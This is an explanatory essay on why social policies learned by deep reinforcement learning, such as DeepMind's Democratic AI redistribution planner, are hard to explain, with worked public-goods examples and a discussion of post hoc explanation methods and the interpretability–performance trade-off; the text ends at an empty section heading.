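# Explaining social policies learned by deep reinforcement learning: expressive power against interpretability

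## What is a learned social policy, and what does it mean to explain one?

A learned social policy is a rule, obtained by training a neural network, for setting taxes, sharing out public money or dividing a common resource. Economists call such a rule a mechanism because it determines what each person receives or pays based on what people do or report. Income taxes and auctions are both mechanisms. Economists usually derive mechanisms from equations that describe how people will respond, but the equations soon become too hard to solve. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025), a review of the newer approach, notes that even an auction with two bidders and two items remains only partly solved. Researchers can avoid these equations by training a network instead. They specify the result they want, such as high output, low inequality or the approval of the people concerned,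 and a computer searches for a rule that achieves it. The search produces a working rule without stating a reason for it, and the people who live under the rule may well ask for that reason.

### The public goods game

*Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) describes a game small enough to work through by hand. Four people each received new coins every round. One player, the "head", always received 10 coins, and the other three, the "tail" players, received equal amounts, such as 4 each. Each player privately decided how many coins to keep and put the rest into a common fund. The fund grew by a factor of 1.6, and a rule then divided it among the four.

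Economists call this a public goods game, and the multiplier is what makes it difficult. If the rule splits the fund equally, each coin contributed returns 0.4 coins to every player, so the group gains 0.6 coins overall but the contributor loses 0.6. Everyone is better off if all players contribute than if none do, but each player earns more by keeping their own coins while the others contribute.

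Suppose the endowments are 10, 4, 4 and 4. The head player gives 5 coins, two tail players give all 4, and the last tail player gives 2. The 15 coins become 24. Koster and colleagues compared three hand-made rules for dividing such a fund. The strict egalitarian rule splits it equally. The libertarian rule returns 1.6 times what each player put in. The liberal egalitarian rule pays in proportion to the fraction of their endowment that each player gave. Here the fractions are ½, 1, 1 and ½, which add up to 3, so a player who gave everything receives a third of the fund and a player who gave half receives a sixth.

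| Player | Endowment | Gives | Strict egalitarian | Libertarian | Liberal egalitarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 10 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 4 |
| Tail 1 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 6.4 | 8 |
| Tail 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 6.4 | 8 |
| Tail 3 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 3.2 | 4 |

The incentives become clear when we add back the coins each player kept. Under the equal split, the third tail player finishes the round with 8 coins, while the two who gave everything finish with 6. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the head player finishes with 9 coins but would have had 10 by giving nothing. Koster and colleagues saw both effects among 756 players. Contributions fell from round to round under the equal split. Under the liberal egalitarian rule with unequal endowments, tail players soon learned to give, but the head player's contributions stayed flat, which left less to share. Contributions rose under the libertarian rule, but it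 left large gaps between head and tail players.

All three rules belong to one family with two settings. The setting *w* fixes how far a payout depends on the player's own contribution and how far on the other players' contributions. The setting *v* fixes whether contributions count in coins or as fractions of the endowment. The libertarian rule has *w* = 1 and *v* = 0, the liberal egalitarian rule has both at 1, and the equal split has *w* = ¼. In symbols, the liberal egalitarian payout to player *i* is

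*y*ᵢ = 1.6 × *C* × (*ρ*ᵢ / *P*),

where *C* is the sum of all contributions, *ρ*ᵢ is the fraction of the endowment that player *i* gave, and *P* is the sum of those fractions. A person who has this line has the entire rule.

### How a network comes to set the rule

In the second part of the study, a network replaced the formula. Such a network is usually called a planner. Each round, this one received twelve numbers, which were the endowment, the contribution and the ratio between them for each of the four players. It returned four positive numbers that added up to 1, the players' shares of the fund. In reinforcement learning, the function from what a system observes to what it does is called a policy. Here that function is also the social rule, so it is a policy in both the technical and the ordinary sense.

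Deep reinforcement learning shapes the function by trial and error. It adjusts the numerical weights of a many-layered network so that the network's actions earn more of a numerical reward, which in this study was votes. Training took more games than paid participants could have played. Koster and colleagues adjusted the planner 10,000 times and simulated 1,024 ten-round games for each adjustment, or about ten million games in all.

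Virtual players did so instead. These are networks that Koster and colleagues trained to imitate people, using roughly 4,000 sets of data from pilot games. Each virtual player took in what all four group members had received, given and earned, kept a memory of earlier rounds, and produced a probability for each possible contribution from 0 to 10 coins. In the pilot games, people's votes had depended most on their payouts relative to their endowments, so a simple formula made each virtual player more likely to vote for the rule that had given it the higher payout relative to its endowment.

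Koster and colleagues then trained the planner to win as many of these votes as possible against the liberal egalitarian rule, the strongest hand-made rival in their simulations. They then froze the planner's weights and recruited new people to play ten rounds under its rule and ten under a rival. These players voted for the rule they wanted to play again for money. The frozen rule, called the Human Centred Redistribution Mechanism (HCRM), won more votes overall than each of the three hand-made rules.

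Other projects use the same general setup with different components. In the AI Economist, which Tacchetti and colleagues also review, the planner sets income tax brackets in a simulated economy. Its reward is productivity multiplied by equality, and the simulated workers pursue their own gain without imitating anyone. In both projects, the researchers choose what the planner observes, what it is rewarded for and which population it trains on. They do not write the rule itself, which is whatever the network's weights compute after training, and they have no formula to give a player who asks for it.

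### Transparency, interpretability and post hoc explanation

A player who asks for an explanation of a policy might want transparency, interpretability or a post hoc explanation. Transparency means that someone publishes the rule, the code, the data or the training process, whether or not anyone can understand them. A policy is interpretable if a person can follow its own workings and use them to predict its decisions. A post hoc explanation is an account of a policy's decisions that a separate method produces after training, and it may not be faithful to the policy.

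The experiment was a case of interpretability without transparency. According to Koster and colleagues, players did not know how the proceeds would be shared, only that a "referee A" made the decisions in one set of ten rounds and a "referee B" in the next. One referee was a fixed rule, which in some groups was the equal split. That is one of the easiest rules to follow, but the players had to work it out from their payouts.

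Conversely, a policy can be fully disclosed without being interpretable. Suppose the organisers publish every weight of a planner that also keeps track of all past rounds. Anyone with a laptop could run the network and reproduce the third tail player's payout exactly. That player could also rerun it with a contribution of 3 coins to see what she would have received. But she would need a new run for every case that interested her, and she could not learn from the list of results what the network responds to.

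A post hoc explanation can exist where neither of the other two does. Suppose that the organisers keep their planner secret, that its payouts in the round above are 4, 8, 8 and 4, and that a second program supplies reasons for them. The program might report that payouts follow the fraction of the endowment given, or that anyone who gives everything receives a third of the fund and the others split the rest. Both accounts fit the round exactly. If the third tail player gave 3 coins instead of 2, the fund would rise to 25.6. She would then receive about 5.9 coins under the first account, a gain of 1.9, but only about 4.3 under the second, a gain of less than 0.3. At least one account of the planner is therefore false, and a player who believed it would make the wrong choice in the next round. Fitting past decisions is thus weak evidence that an explanation is faithful, and predicting new cases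 is a harder test.

### What people ask to have explained, and who asks

The third tail player may complain about her payout of 4 coins. The liberal egalitarian rule can fully explain it. She contributed half her endowment, and the fractions contributed by the whole group add up to 3, so she received a sixth of the pool. The explanation can also include advice, since if she had contributed her whole endowment of 4 coins, she would have received about 7.8 and finished the round 1.8 coins better off.

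She may want the whole rule instead. She can't learn from the reason for a single payout how the rule treats a player who gives nothing, or whether it would treat her differently if she had 10 coins. She has to see how the rule treats players in other positions to judge whether it is fair, and not only whether someone applied it correctly.

Or she may ask how anyone came to choose this rule. The liberal egalitarian rule rests on an argument in political philosophy that one can accept or reject. Koster and colleagues trace it to Ronald Dworkin, and it holds that people should answer for their choices but not for the advantages they started with. A learned rule results from researchers' decisions about the reward, the rival, the voting formula and the people whose play the virtual players imitate. When Koster and colleagues trained a planner in the same way on virtual players that instead maximised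 their own earnings, it learned a different rule for unequal endowments, which neglected the head player and paid out mainly to the tails. Even an exact formula for that rule would leave out the most important fact about its origin, which is an assumption about how people behave.

A good explanation depends as much on who asks for it as on what it explains. A researcher looks for faults, such as a planner that wins votes through a quirk of the virtual players that real people do not share. For this purpose, Koster and colleagues drew what they call "beach plots", coloured surfaces that show the head player's share of the fund for every combination of head and tail contributions. These plots suit a specialist with time to study them.

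An official has to decide whether to adopt a rule, defend it to the people it disadvantages, and amend it when circumstances change. Koster and colleagues assign this role to elected representatives, and present their method as a way to develop policies while leaving implementation to humans. The official needs the whole rule, in words that can go into a regulation, and needs to know how it came about, because critics will ask.

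The person affected by a policy has to decide how much to contribute and whether to object. Simplicity is a poor guide to what this person finds clear, so clarity has to be measured. In questions after the game, players rated HCRM as more transparent and predictable than the equal split, which Koster and colleagues call perhaps incongruous. The reason may be that players saw only payouts, and under an equal split three quarters of a player's payout depends on what the other three people give. Nobody in the study received the rules in words, and Koster and colleagues leave open whether people would have responded differently if they had.

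### The problem, and how far the work has gone

Tacchetti and colleagues write in PNAS that social policies "gain legitimacy by being transparent and interpretable". But the outputs of deep networks are often hard to interpret, so there are only weak guarantees that a mechanism designed with them will be explainable to its users or to others it affects. They consider building systems that are both powerful and interpretable an unsolved problem across AI research, and possibly a fundamental trade-off. Seven of the nine authors work at Google DeepMind, and several of them carried out the Democratic AI study, so they are partly describing the limits of their own method.

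The claim about networks is uncontroversial, but the claim about legitimacy is a premise for which the article cites no evidence. *Do You Trust the Process?* (2025), which models how reinforcement learning affects a community's trust in its institutions, offers some support by citing Purves and Davis for the finding that opaque AI reduces citizens' trust in institutions. The premise also combines two properties, although the game shows that a policy can have one without the other, and it does not settle which of them a policy would need more. Votes cannot settle this either. The players in the Democratic AI study voted for rules that nobody had disclosed to them, so their votes show how much they liked the results of a rule but not whether they would accept its authority.

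Tacchetti and colleagues also place the research "largely at a proof-of-concept stage" and report that practitioners do not consider such mechanisms ready for use. That judgement is more than two years old, since PNAS accepted the article in July 2024, but later work gives little reason to revise it. The tax-setting planner in *Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning* (2025) governs simulated agents that gather wood and stone and build houses. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) presents its planner as a computational tool for finding allocation rules. Rawat's *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists field deployments in areas such as recommendations, marketplaces and operations, but the results it gives for learned tax policies come from simulators. One of these policies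 achieved a nineteenfold improvement over the 2022 US federal income tax schedule in its simulated economy, a gain large enough to cast doubt on the simulator.

Public health has come closer to real use. *Do You Trust the Process?* states that reinforcement learning has helped to design real policies in many areas, though it describes its COVID-19 examples as proposals. Bolshov and Chumachenko (2026), in *Reinforcement learning for policymaking in epidemic control*, reviewed 13 studies that used deep reinforcement learning to choose restrictions such as lockdowns and school closures, all in simulated epidemics. Another review, *Reinforcement learning for healthcare operations management*, found no lockdown or mobility policy in practice that relied on reinforcement learning alone. It does report that in the summer of 2020 Bastani and colleagues used a bandit algorithm, a simpler, related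 method that learns from the immediate result of each choice, to allocate test kits across 40 Greek borders. That system distributed a scarce public resource among real travellers, but it did not set taxes or incomes.

Searches of the news and the research literature up to October 2026 found no government that has put into force a tax or redistribution rule learned by deep reinforcement learning, though one may exist. The best evidence on how people respond to such rules therefore comes from volunteers in online games, who in the Democratic AI study earned at most £8 for about half an hour of play.

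## Why are policies trained by deep reinforcement learning hard to explain to the people they affect?

Even when a planner's weights are published, a player who wants to know the reasons for its decisions faces several obstacles. These come from the network, its training and the presence of other players. Computer scientists' explanation methods remove only some of them.

### No weight stands for a reason

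The planner behind HCRM is small by current standards, but the layer sizes that Koster and colleagues report imply about 7,700 weights. The liberal egalitarian rule has only two settings and a growth factor. Each unit in the planner's first layer multiplies two players' endowments, contributions and ratios by its own weights, adds the results and converts the sum to a value between −1 and 1. Later layers do the same with the outputs of earlier ones.

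HCRM returned almost nothing to players unless they gave about half their endowment. "You gave less than half" would be a good explanation for a low payout, but no single weight in the network contains that threshold. It results from thousands of multiplications, so Koster and colleagues had to read it off their beach plots.

A player given a complete table of payouts would still have to find that threshold herself. With endowments of 10, 4, 4 and 4 coins, the table would have 11 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 1,375 rows, one for each combination of contributions in a round. If the policy also had a memory, the number of cases would multiply with every round.

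### The justification lies in later rounds

In *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2024) trained a planner for a game in which each round affects the next. A common pool starts with 200 units. The planner offers units to four players, who keep some and return the rest. Returned units grow by 40%, but the pool cannot exceed 200 or recover once it reaches zero. The planner had a memory, and its reward was the total the players kept over 40 rounds.

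When a player kept everything she received in a round, the planner typically offered her nothing for about one to five rounds and then made a more generous offer. Such a player may ask why she received nothing in round 12 and a large offer in round 13. Her own conduct cannot explain the difference, because she received nothing in round 12 and so had nothing to return. The pool may have grown in the meantime, and the planner did respond to its size, but that explains only the timing of the offer, which is justified by what she is likely to do with it.

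Koster and colleagues write that the generous offer is "presumably" meant to coax players back into the game. As evidence, they report that the planner's offers were most closely related to what players returned in the same round, whereas offers under a rule that allocates in proportion to past returns follow the previous round's returns. This pattern is consistent with coaxing but doesn't prove it, because a larger offer also enables a player to return more.

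The earlier public goods planner raises the same difficulty. When all endowments were equal, it paid generous players more than a proportional rule would have. Tacchetti and colleagues write that this was "presumably" so that they learned the best strategy faster. Training strengthened whatever behaviour raised the reward but left no record of how that behaviour raised it, so even the designers have to infer its purpose.

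Methods for explaining other kinds of machine learning help little here. A network that labels images gets a correct answer for each image, so one can ask what in the image led to the label. In reinforcement learning, a reward may arrive long after the action that earned it, so identifying that action is a problem in itself. Krajna, Brcic and colleagues (2022), in *Explainability in reinforcement learning*, give this difficulty as one reason why the field has produced far fewer explanation methods than supervised learning.

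### The justification depends on a model of other people

Withholding offers helps only if players later come back and contribute. During training, the prediction that they would came from virtual players, which were networks imitating earlier participants. A full answer to the excluded player would therefore be that these networks tended to return more after such a pause, but she may reply that she isn't like the participants they imitated.

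In the common-pool study, the virtual players closely predicted the results for new human groups, including how much the groups earned and how unequal their earnings were. This is good evidence that the model can forecast group results, but it does not show how a particular person would have reacted. In the Democratic AI study, the virtual players also had to respond to payouts unlike any in the human data, because the planner tried new rules as it learned.

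A wrong model of how people behave can produce a rule whose justification fails in practice. Koster and colleagues trained a planner on virtual players that maximised their earnings, and its rule for unequal endowments favoured the tail players. The rule had succeeded in training, but human head players quickly stopped contributing, which hurt everyone, including the tail players. Of 736 people who played under both this rule and HCRM, 57.2% preferred HCRM.

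Taxes depend just as heavily on such models. The elasticity of income is how strongly people's earnings respond to a tax. According to Tacchetti and colleagues, the optimal rate can range from about 20% to about 80% depending on the elasticity the modeller assumes. To understand why she pays 70%, a taxpayer would have to examine an estimate of how millions of others would behave at a different rate.

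### An explanation can reveal other people's data

In the worked example, the explanation of the third tail player's payout of 4 coins used two numbers, the fraction of her endowment that she gave (2 of 4 coins) and the sum of all four players' fractions, which was 3. She can put these into the liberal egalitarian formula:

4 = 1.6 × *C* × (½ / 3), so *C* = 15.

The other three players therefore gave 13 coins, and their fractions add up to 2.5. If the head player gave *h* coins and the other two tail players gave *t* coins between them, then *h* + *t* = 13 and *h*/10 + *t*/4 = 2.5. The only solution is *h* = 5 and *t* = 8. Since no tail player has more than 4 coins, each of the other two gave 4. If she had known only the rule and her own payout, five pairs of *h* and *t* would have been possible, but the explanation let her work out everyone's exact contribution.

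An explanation of the planner's decision in a single round can reveal what other players contributed. This did no harm in the experiment, where players saw one another's contributions after each round, but in a tax system the equivalent figures would be other people's incomes. Koster and colleagues argue that their planner's lack of memory protects privacy because the planner cannot track anyone's history. That limits what the planner can store, but explaining its decision can still reveal contributions from the current round.

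One person's payout can also depend on many other people. In *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games*, 50 simulated people each belong to several overlapping pools, one centred on themselves and one on each neighbour. A person's income therefore depends on contributions by her neighbours' neighbours, whom she may never have dealt with. The planner's inputs also include averages over the whole population, so a complete explanation of one payout would involve all 50 people.

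Some explanations consist entirely of other people's records. *Accountability in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Hüyük and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that represents a new case as a weighted mixture of past cases and chooses the action with the best weighted outcome. Those past cases serve as the explanation. In the paper's example of allocating ventilators, a doctor might reasonably consult earlier patients' files. But a benefits office could hardly give a claimant her neighbours' files, and if it obscured details to protect their privacy, she could no longer check the calculation.

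### A high reward does not single out one rule

An official who answers every question by saying that the rule earned the highest reward in training gives a sufficient reason only if no other rule did equally well. In the last round of the public goods game, the planner divides a fund of 24 coins, and total earnings are the same however it divides them. If the reward is total earnings, the planner scores the same whether the third tail player receives 4 coins or 8, so the reward cannot explain why she received 4.

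The common-pool study contains a case close to this, though it compares a network with a hand-built rule rather than two training runs. Koster and colleagues tested their planner against a simple rule that divided the pool more equally when it was fuller. The two did not differ detectably in the players' total earnings, but the hand-built rule produced less inequality. A poorer player under the planner could fairly ask why she had to live with the less equal policy, and saying that it maximised earnings would not answer her question. When the researchers later retrained the planner on more human data, players did earn more under it than under the hand-built rule, though again with greater inequality.

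The result of training also depends on chance and on the researchers' starting points. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* reports eight training runs for each of several set-ups. When the planner began by imitating three hand-written teacher rules, seven of the eight runs ended with more than 90% of the population cooperating. Without teachers, no run succeeded, and cooperation averaged about 5%. These figures don't show whether the seven successful planners learned the same rule, but an explanation of why a planner uses its rule has to include which teachers the researchers chose and which run they kept.

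### How post hoc methods work

Most explanation methods for reinforcement learning were designed for a single robot or game player. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2022) reviews only these methods. Four of them could be adapted to a planner that divides money among people.

**Feature attribution** scores each input by its influence on a decision. Some methods change an input slightly and record how the output changes, while others compute the derivative of the output with respect to the input. For policies that act on images, a saliency map colours the regions with the highest scores. In the worked example, the third tail player's own contribution scores much higher than the head player's, because her payout under the liberal egalitarian rule would rise by about 1.9 coins if she gave one coin more, but by only 0.13 if the head player did.

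Researchers have used similar probes on social planners. Koster and colleagues fed their common-pool planner false information about the size of the pool. The planner punished players more when the pool seemed low, and made larger and more equal offers when the pool seemed full. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* applies an attribution analysis to 1,000 snapshots of its simulated population, and separately changes the planner's input for a person's wealth without changing her actual contribution.

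Attribution replaces the many weights with a few scores, but these depend on the size of the change used to compute them. A tail player who gave none of her 4 coins under HCRM might gain almost nothing from giving one. An attribution based on one coin would make her contribution seem unimportant, even though a second coin could take her to the threshold. The scores also leave out later rounds and the reactions of others.

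**Counterfactual explanations** avoid the threshold problem by identifying the smallest change that would have led to a different decision. A player can act on "Had you given 2 more coins, you would have received a full share" without understanding the network. Like attribution, this method addresses only the difficulty caused by the network's many weights. The explanation is exact for a single round of the public goods game, in which everyone chooses at the same time and the planner has no memory. Over several rounds, the other players would react to the larger contribution, so the explanation needs virtual players to predict their reactions, and errors in those predictions can make it wrong.

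**Reward decomposition** addresses the justification that lies in the future. Many systems estimate a Q-value, which is the total reward they can expect after taking an action *a* in a situation *s*. If the designers can write the reward as a sum of meaningful parts, they can split the Q-value in the same way:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *Q*₁(*s*, *a*) + *Q*₂(*s*, *a*) + …

The reward in the common-pool game is the sum of what the four players keep, so it can be split by player. Suppose an offer to the excluded player led to predicted earnings of 60 for her and 200 for the others, and withholding it led to 50 and 230. She could see that her exclusion lowers her predicted earnings by 10 and raises the others' by 30. This is much closer to a justification than a list of influential inputs, but the figures still come from the model of other people. The method also needs a reward that is a sum, whereas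 the AI Economist's is a product. Taking logarithms would turn the product into a sum, but a planner trained on the logarithm would have a different objective and might learn different taxes.

**Accounts of intended outcomes** describe the expected future that led the system to prefer an action. *What Did You Think Would Happen?* (Yau, Russell and Hadfield, 2020) collects this information during training. The method stores a "belief map" alongside each Q-value, which is a running estimate of how often each later situation will follow from the action. The same updates change both, so multiplying the expected number of visits to each situation by its reward and summing the results gives the Q-value. An excluded player could use such a map to see whether the planner's estimate depended on her returning to the game or on the other players continuing without her.

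Yau and colleagues also argue that nobody can recover such an account after training if several policies are optimal. In their proof, two paths lead from a starting point to the same reward of 2. The stored value of the starting point is 2 whichever path the system learned to take, so nobody can work out the path from that value. The problem arises because the rewards do not single out one policy. Belief maps help by recording which of the equally good futures the system learned to expect.

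The proof is narrower than it sounds, because anyone who can run the finished policy can watch which path it takes. But watching it does not reveal a mistaken expectation. Yau and colleagues deliberately trained one blackjack player badly, and it stopped drawing cards too early. Its belief map showed that it overestimated the risk of going over 21. A planner could likewise exclude a player because it wrongly expects her never to return anything, and a record of the games played would not expose the error. The mathematical guarantee that belief maps match the Q-values holds for systems that store their values in a table, but not for deep networks.

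None of the four methods protects other people's data. Attribution and counterfactuals can expose more of it, since each answer gives a curious player another equation for working it out.

### Tests of faithfulness and usefulness

*A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the usual test of whether an explanation is faithful. Researchers remove the inputs or moments that the explanation marks as critical and measure how far the system's performance drops. A large drop is evidence that the explanation is faithful. For a social planner, this test would measure the wrong thing, because performance means the total reward. An input could determine whether one player receives 4 coins or 8 but barely affect the total.

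Another measure, fidelity, compares decisions directly. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) defines it as the percentage of situations in which a simpler, readable policy takes the same action as the original. Such scores can be fragile. In *xSRL* (2024), which tested explanations of systems trained to act safely, the action fidelity score for one system fell to 42.8% when an adversary interfered with it. To apply the measure to a planner, whose payouts vary continuously, someone would have to decide how many coins of error still count as a match. An average can also hide who bears the errors. An account that was right about all three tail players and always wrong about the head player would score 75%.

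Tests with people are rarer and provide little evidence about lay users. The SILVER study showed 30 participants, all trained in reinforcement learning, situations from the arcade game *Ms. Pac-Man* together with a decision tree (a chart of if–then questions) and asked them to infer the tree's next action. The tree had performed better than the network it was meant to explain, so the two must have acted differently in some situations, and a participant who predicted the tree perfectly could still have been wrong about the network.

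Milani and colleagues cite Anderson and colleagues (2019) for the view that reward-based explanations may help laypeople understand how a system's objectives shape its decisions. They also cite Atrey and colleagues (2020), who concluded that saliency maps are insufficient for explaining reinforcement learning because the conclusions people draw from them are highly subjective. Milani and colleagues are most worried about systems that learn to produce verbal reasons by imitating the reasons people gave for similar actions. Such reasons may sound convincing and increase trust even if they have no connection to how the system decided.

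All of this evidence comes from games and control tasks in which the policy does not divide anything among people. It does not measure how well an explanation would serve a player who has just lost part of her income.

### What a faithful explanation leaves open

Suppose the excluded player in the common-pool game receives a completely accurate explanation. She learns that she loses 10 units by being excluded, that the others gain 30, and that the forecast is sound. She may still object that nobody asked her whether a gain to others should outweigh her loss. The planner's reward counts a unit the same whoever receives it. A reward that gave more weight to the poorest player might have led to a different decision, and the explanation gives no reason to prefer one reward over the other.

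Her next question also depends on what she already knows. Krajna and colleagues adopt the view that a fact explains something only to a person who didn't already know it. A player who knows the rule but not its purpose needs to hear about the forecast, while one who knows both may want to know how to appeal. None of the four methods was built to find out what a player already knows.

The head player in the Democratic AI study is in a harder position. He could learn exactly how HCRM computed his share and how many votes it was likely to win, but he would still have only one vote against the tail players' three. Koster and colleagues acknowledge the risk of a tyranny of the majority and suggest changing the planner's reward to protect minorities, much as laws do. Someone would then have to decide how much protection the head player deserves, and he could reasonably demand that they justify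 that decision, in addition to an explanation of the planner's policy.

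## Must a policy that people can understand perform worse?

If explanations produced after training leave so many questions unanswered, an official might prefer a policy that people can understand from the start. The usual objection is that such a policy would perform worse. Tacchetti and colleagues suspect a fundamental trade-off, and write that the expressiveness of deep reinforcement learning often makes its policies harder to interpret. Brookings' *The tensions between explainable AI and good public policy* makes a similar claim about machine learning in government. Babic and Cohen (2023) warn in a law review article that choosing an interpretable model sometimes means accepting lower accuracy, in medicine and elsewhere. The qualifiers "often" and "sometimes" leave open whether the loss is unavoidable and how large it is.

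### The price of interpretability

A policy class is the set of all policies that a given design can represent, and its expressive power is how large and varied that set is. The formula with settings *w* and *v* in the public goods game defines a small class, because two numbers fully specify each policy. The planner network has thousands of weights and defines a much larger class.

Let *W*(*π*) be the welfare that a policy *π* produces, by whatever measure the designers choose. Let *F* be the full class and *R* the readable class. The price of interpretability is

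price = max *W*(*π*) over *F* − max *W*(*π*) over *R*.

If *F* contains every policy in *R*, restricting the search to readable policies cannot improve the best achievable performance, because the best readable policy is also in *F*. The restriction loses no performance if no policy in *F* beats that one.

The performance lost by restricting policies to the readable class *R* depends on how broadly the designers define *R*. No choice of *w* and *v* reproduces HCRM's threshold at about half the endowment, but one more sentence could state such a threshold. Adding rules with that threshold to *R* might therefore reduce the loss while keeping every rule short. The loss also depends on *W*. In the last round of the game, it is zero if *W* is total earnings, because the division of the fund cannot change that total, but it may be positive if *W* counts votes.

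Both maxima are the performance of the best policy in a class, and there is rarely proof that training has found that policy. The gap between a trained network and a hand-made formula is therefore not the same as the performance lost by requiring interpretability, although it is usually all an experiment can measure.

### From the best policy to the one people live under

A trained policy's performance depends on the best policy its class can represent, how close training comes to it, and how much performance is lost when real people replace the simulator. The numbers below are invented to show how these factors can reverse a ranking of policies.

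| | Flexible policy | Readable policy |
|---|---|---|
| Best score in the class, in simulation | 106 | 97 |
| Lost because training misses the best policy | 6 | 1 |
| Score of the trained policy, in simulation | 100 | 96 |
| Lost when real people replace simulated ones | 12 | 4 |
| Score of the trained policy, with real people | 88 | 92 |

In the simulator, the price of interpretability is 9 points, and the trained flexible policy beats the trained readable one by 4, scoring 100 against 96. With real people it loses by 4, scoring 88 against 92. The price is still not negative, because the flexible class also contains the readable policy, so the best flexible policy must score at least 92 with real people. Training did not select that policy because it rewarded scores in the simulator. An experimenter would see only the scores of the two trained policies and could not tell from them how good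 the best policy in either class was.

A flexible policy may perform worse than a simple one when applied to real people, relative to how each did with virtual players, because it can adapt to details of the virtual players that real people do not share. A rule with two settings can adapt to fewer of these details. Tacchetti and colleagues warn that models of human behaviour can predict poorly outside the situations they were trained on. Networks that imitate people also miss shifts of a whole group from one stable pattern to another, such as the sudden spread of telephones once enough people owned one. Better data on such shifts would have to come from people living under the new mechanism, but the designers need the model before they can build the mechanism.

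Like a readable class, repeatedly testing a policy on people and retraining it can reduce this loss. Tacchetti and colleagues describe a project that started with a random redistribution rule, trained virtual players on people's votes, trained a new planner on those virtual players, and then tried it on new people. After about seven cycles, the planner was more popular than strong rules devised by researchers. HCRM's success with real voters also shows that a flexible policy can keep its lead.

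### The argument that the trade-off is a myth

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. Her claim mainly concerns structured data with meaningful features, such as a person's age or number of past crimes. She argues that deep networks and other complex models often do no better on such data than short lists of rules or simple weighted sums.

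Her best-known example concerns COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. COMPAS draws on more than 130 factors, while an algorithm called CORELS produced a model with only three rules. This model predicts an arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, or is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three priors. Otherwise it predicts no arrest. On data from Broward County, Florida, COMPAS and the three-rule model had similar accuracy.

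This comparison is weaker evidence about deep networks than it appears. As Rudin explains, experts designed COMPAS without a standard machine-learning algorithm, and it would probably be interpretable if its owner published it. The example therefore shows that a long secret formula may perform no better than three public rules, but it does not test whether a trained network could outperform both.

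Two of Rudin's other examples come closer. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Much larger gains came from interpreting the results, finding errors in the data and trying again. The most accurate models were sparse. In a 2018 credit-scoring competition, the organisers asked for a black box with an explanation, but interpretable models performed just as well. Rudin says she has never encountered a high-stakes problem that required a black box, but she accepts that one could exist.

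She also describes a way to make the trade-off explicit during training. The computer searches for the model that minimises

share of training cases misclassified + *λ* × number of rules.

With *λ* = 0.01, CORELS keeps an extra rule only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point, so the designers decide in advance how much accuracy to give up for a shorter model. The search can be very hard, though CORELS solved the Broward County problem in under a minute. It would be even harder for a social planner, because evaluating each candidate rule means simulating how people respond to it.

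Short models can also lose less accuracy in use, because they have fewer inputs that could be recorded wrongly. Rudin notes that if clerks mistype 1% of the entries in a form with 130 items, more than half of all forms will contain an error. If the mistakes are independent, the figure is about 73%, compared with about 3% for a form with three items. A tax or benefit rule that used every available fact about a household would have the same problem, and a simulator with perfect records would not reveal it.

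### Why a good simple rule may exist

Rudin's examples would be less surprising if many different models usually performed about equally well. Semenova, Rudin and Parr develop this idea in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* (2019). They define the Rashomon set as all models in a class whose error is within a chosen margin of the lowest error in that class. If this set is large, and simple models are spread widely through the class, the set will probably contain some simple models.

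Semenova and colleagues give an example in which 1% of a class of 100,000 models are nearly optimal, and the simple class is a random selection from it. With 526 simple models, there is at least a 99% chance that their guarantee holds, meaning that the best simple model performs close to the best model overall. If only 0.1% of the models are nearly optimal, the simple class needs 5,156 members.

Nobody chooses readable rules at random, and Semenova and colleagues call the assumption of random selection artificial. Readable rules may all lie in a part of the class where nothing performs well. Another theorem replaces random selection with two conditions. Every nearly optimal complex model must have a simple model close to it, and a small change in a model must change its error only slightly. Semenova and colleagues consider these conditions natural but admit that most are hard to verify in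 practice.

They do offer indirect evidence. They fitted decision trees of increasing depth or polynomials of increasing degree to all 52 of their datasets. Enlarging the class of models reduced the error at first, but after a certain point it added more models without much further improvement. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) draws a rule of thumb from the theory: if several very different algorithms perform similarly, a simple model of similar accuracy may well exist. This is an easy way to test whether searching for a readable model is worthwhile, but it cannot prove that the search will succeed.

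### Flexible classes need more data

Statistical theory gives another reason why a smaller class can win. Suppose a government wants to learn from *n* past cases who should receive job training. The regret of the rule it learns is the welfare lost compared with the best rule in the same class. Athey and Wager show in *Policy Learning with Observational Data* (2017) that the best guarantees covering a whole class shrink in proportion to

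√(VC / *n*).

The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension measures the expressive power of a class of policies. It is the largest number of cases for which the class can produce every possible pattern of yes and no decisions. A class with a high VC dimension can fit accidents in the data as easily as real patterns. Kitagawa and Tetenov had earlier proved a bound with the same square root. According to *Offline Multi-Action Policy Learning* (2018), their bound applies when the researchers know each person's probability of receiving the treatment, and it worsens when some of these probabilities are very small.

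*Matching-Based Policy Learning* (2024) reports that the VC dimension of a decision tree roughly doubles with each extra level of questions. A tree with six levels therefore has about 16 times the VC dimension of a tree with two. Its guarantee on regret is about four times as loose, and the government would need about 16 times as many cases to match the smaller tree's guarantee.

The bounds apply only to the loss from learning, shown in the second row of the invented table. The learned two-level tree may be nearly as good as the best possible one and still perform badly, because no tree that small can capture who benefits from training. More data strengthens the case for a flexible class because it reduces the loss from learning but doesn't expand what a small class can represent. *Policy Learning with New Treatments* (2022) adds that economists often limit the class for other reasons too,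 including interpretation, fairness and political constraints, so a limit can make a rule easier to defend as well as easier to learn.

### What changes when people react

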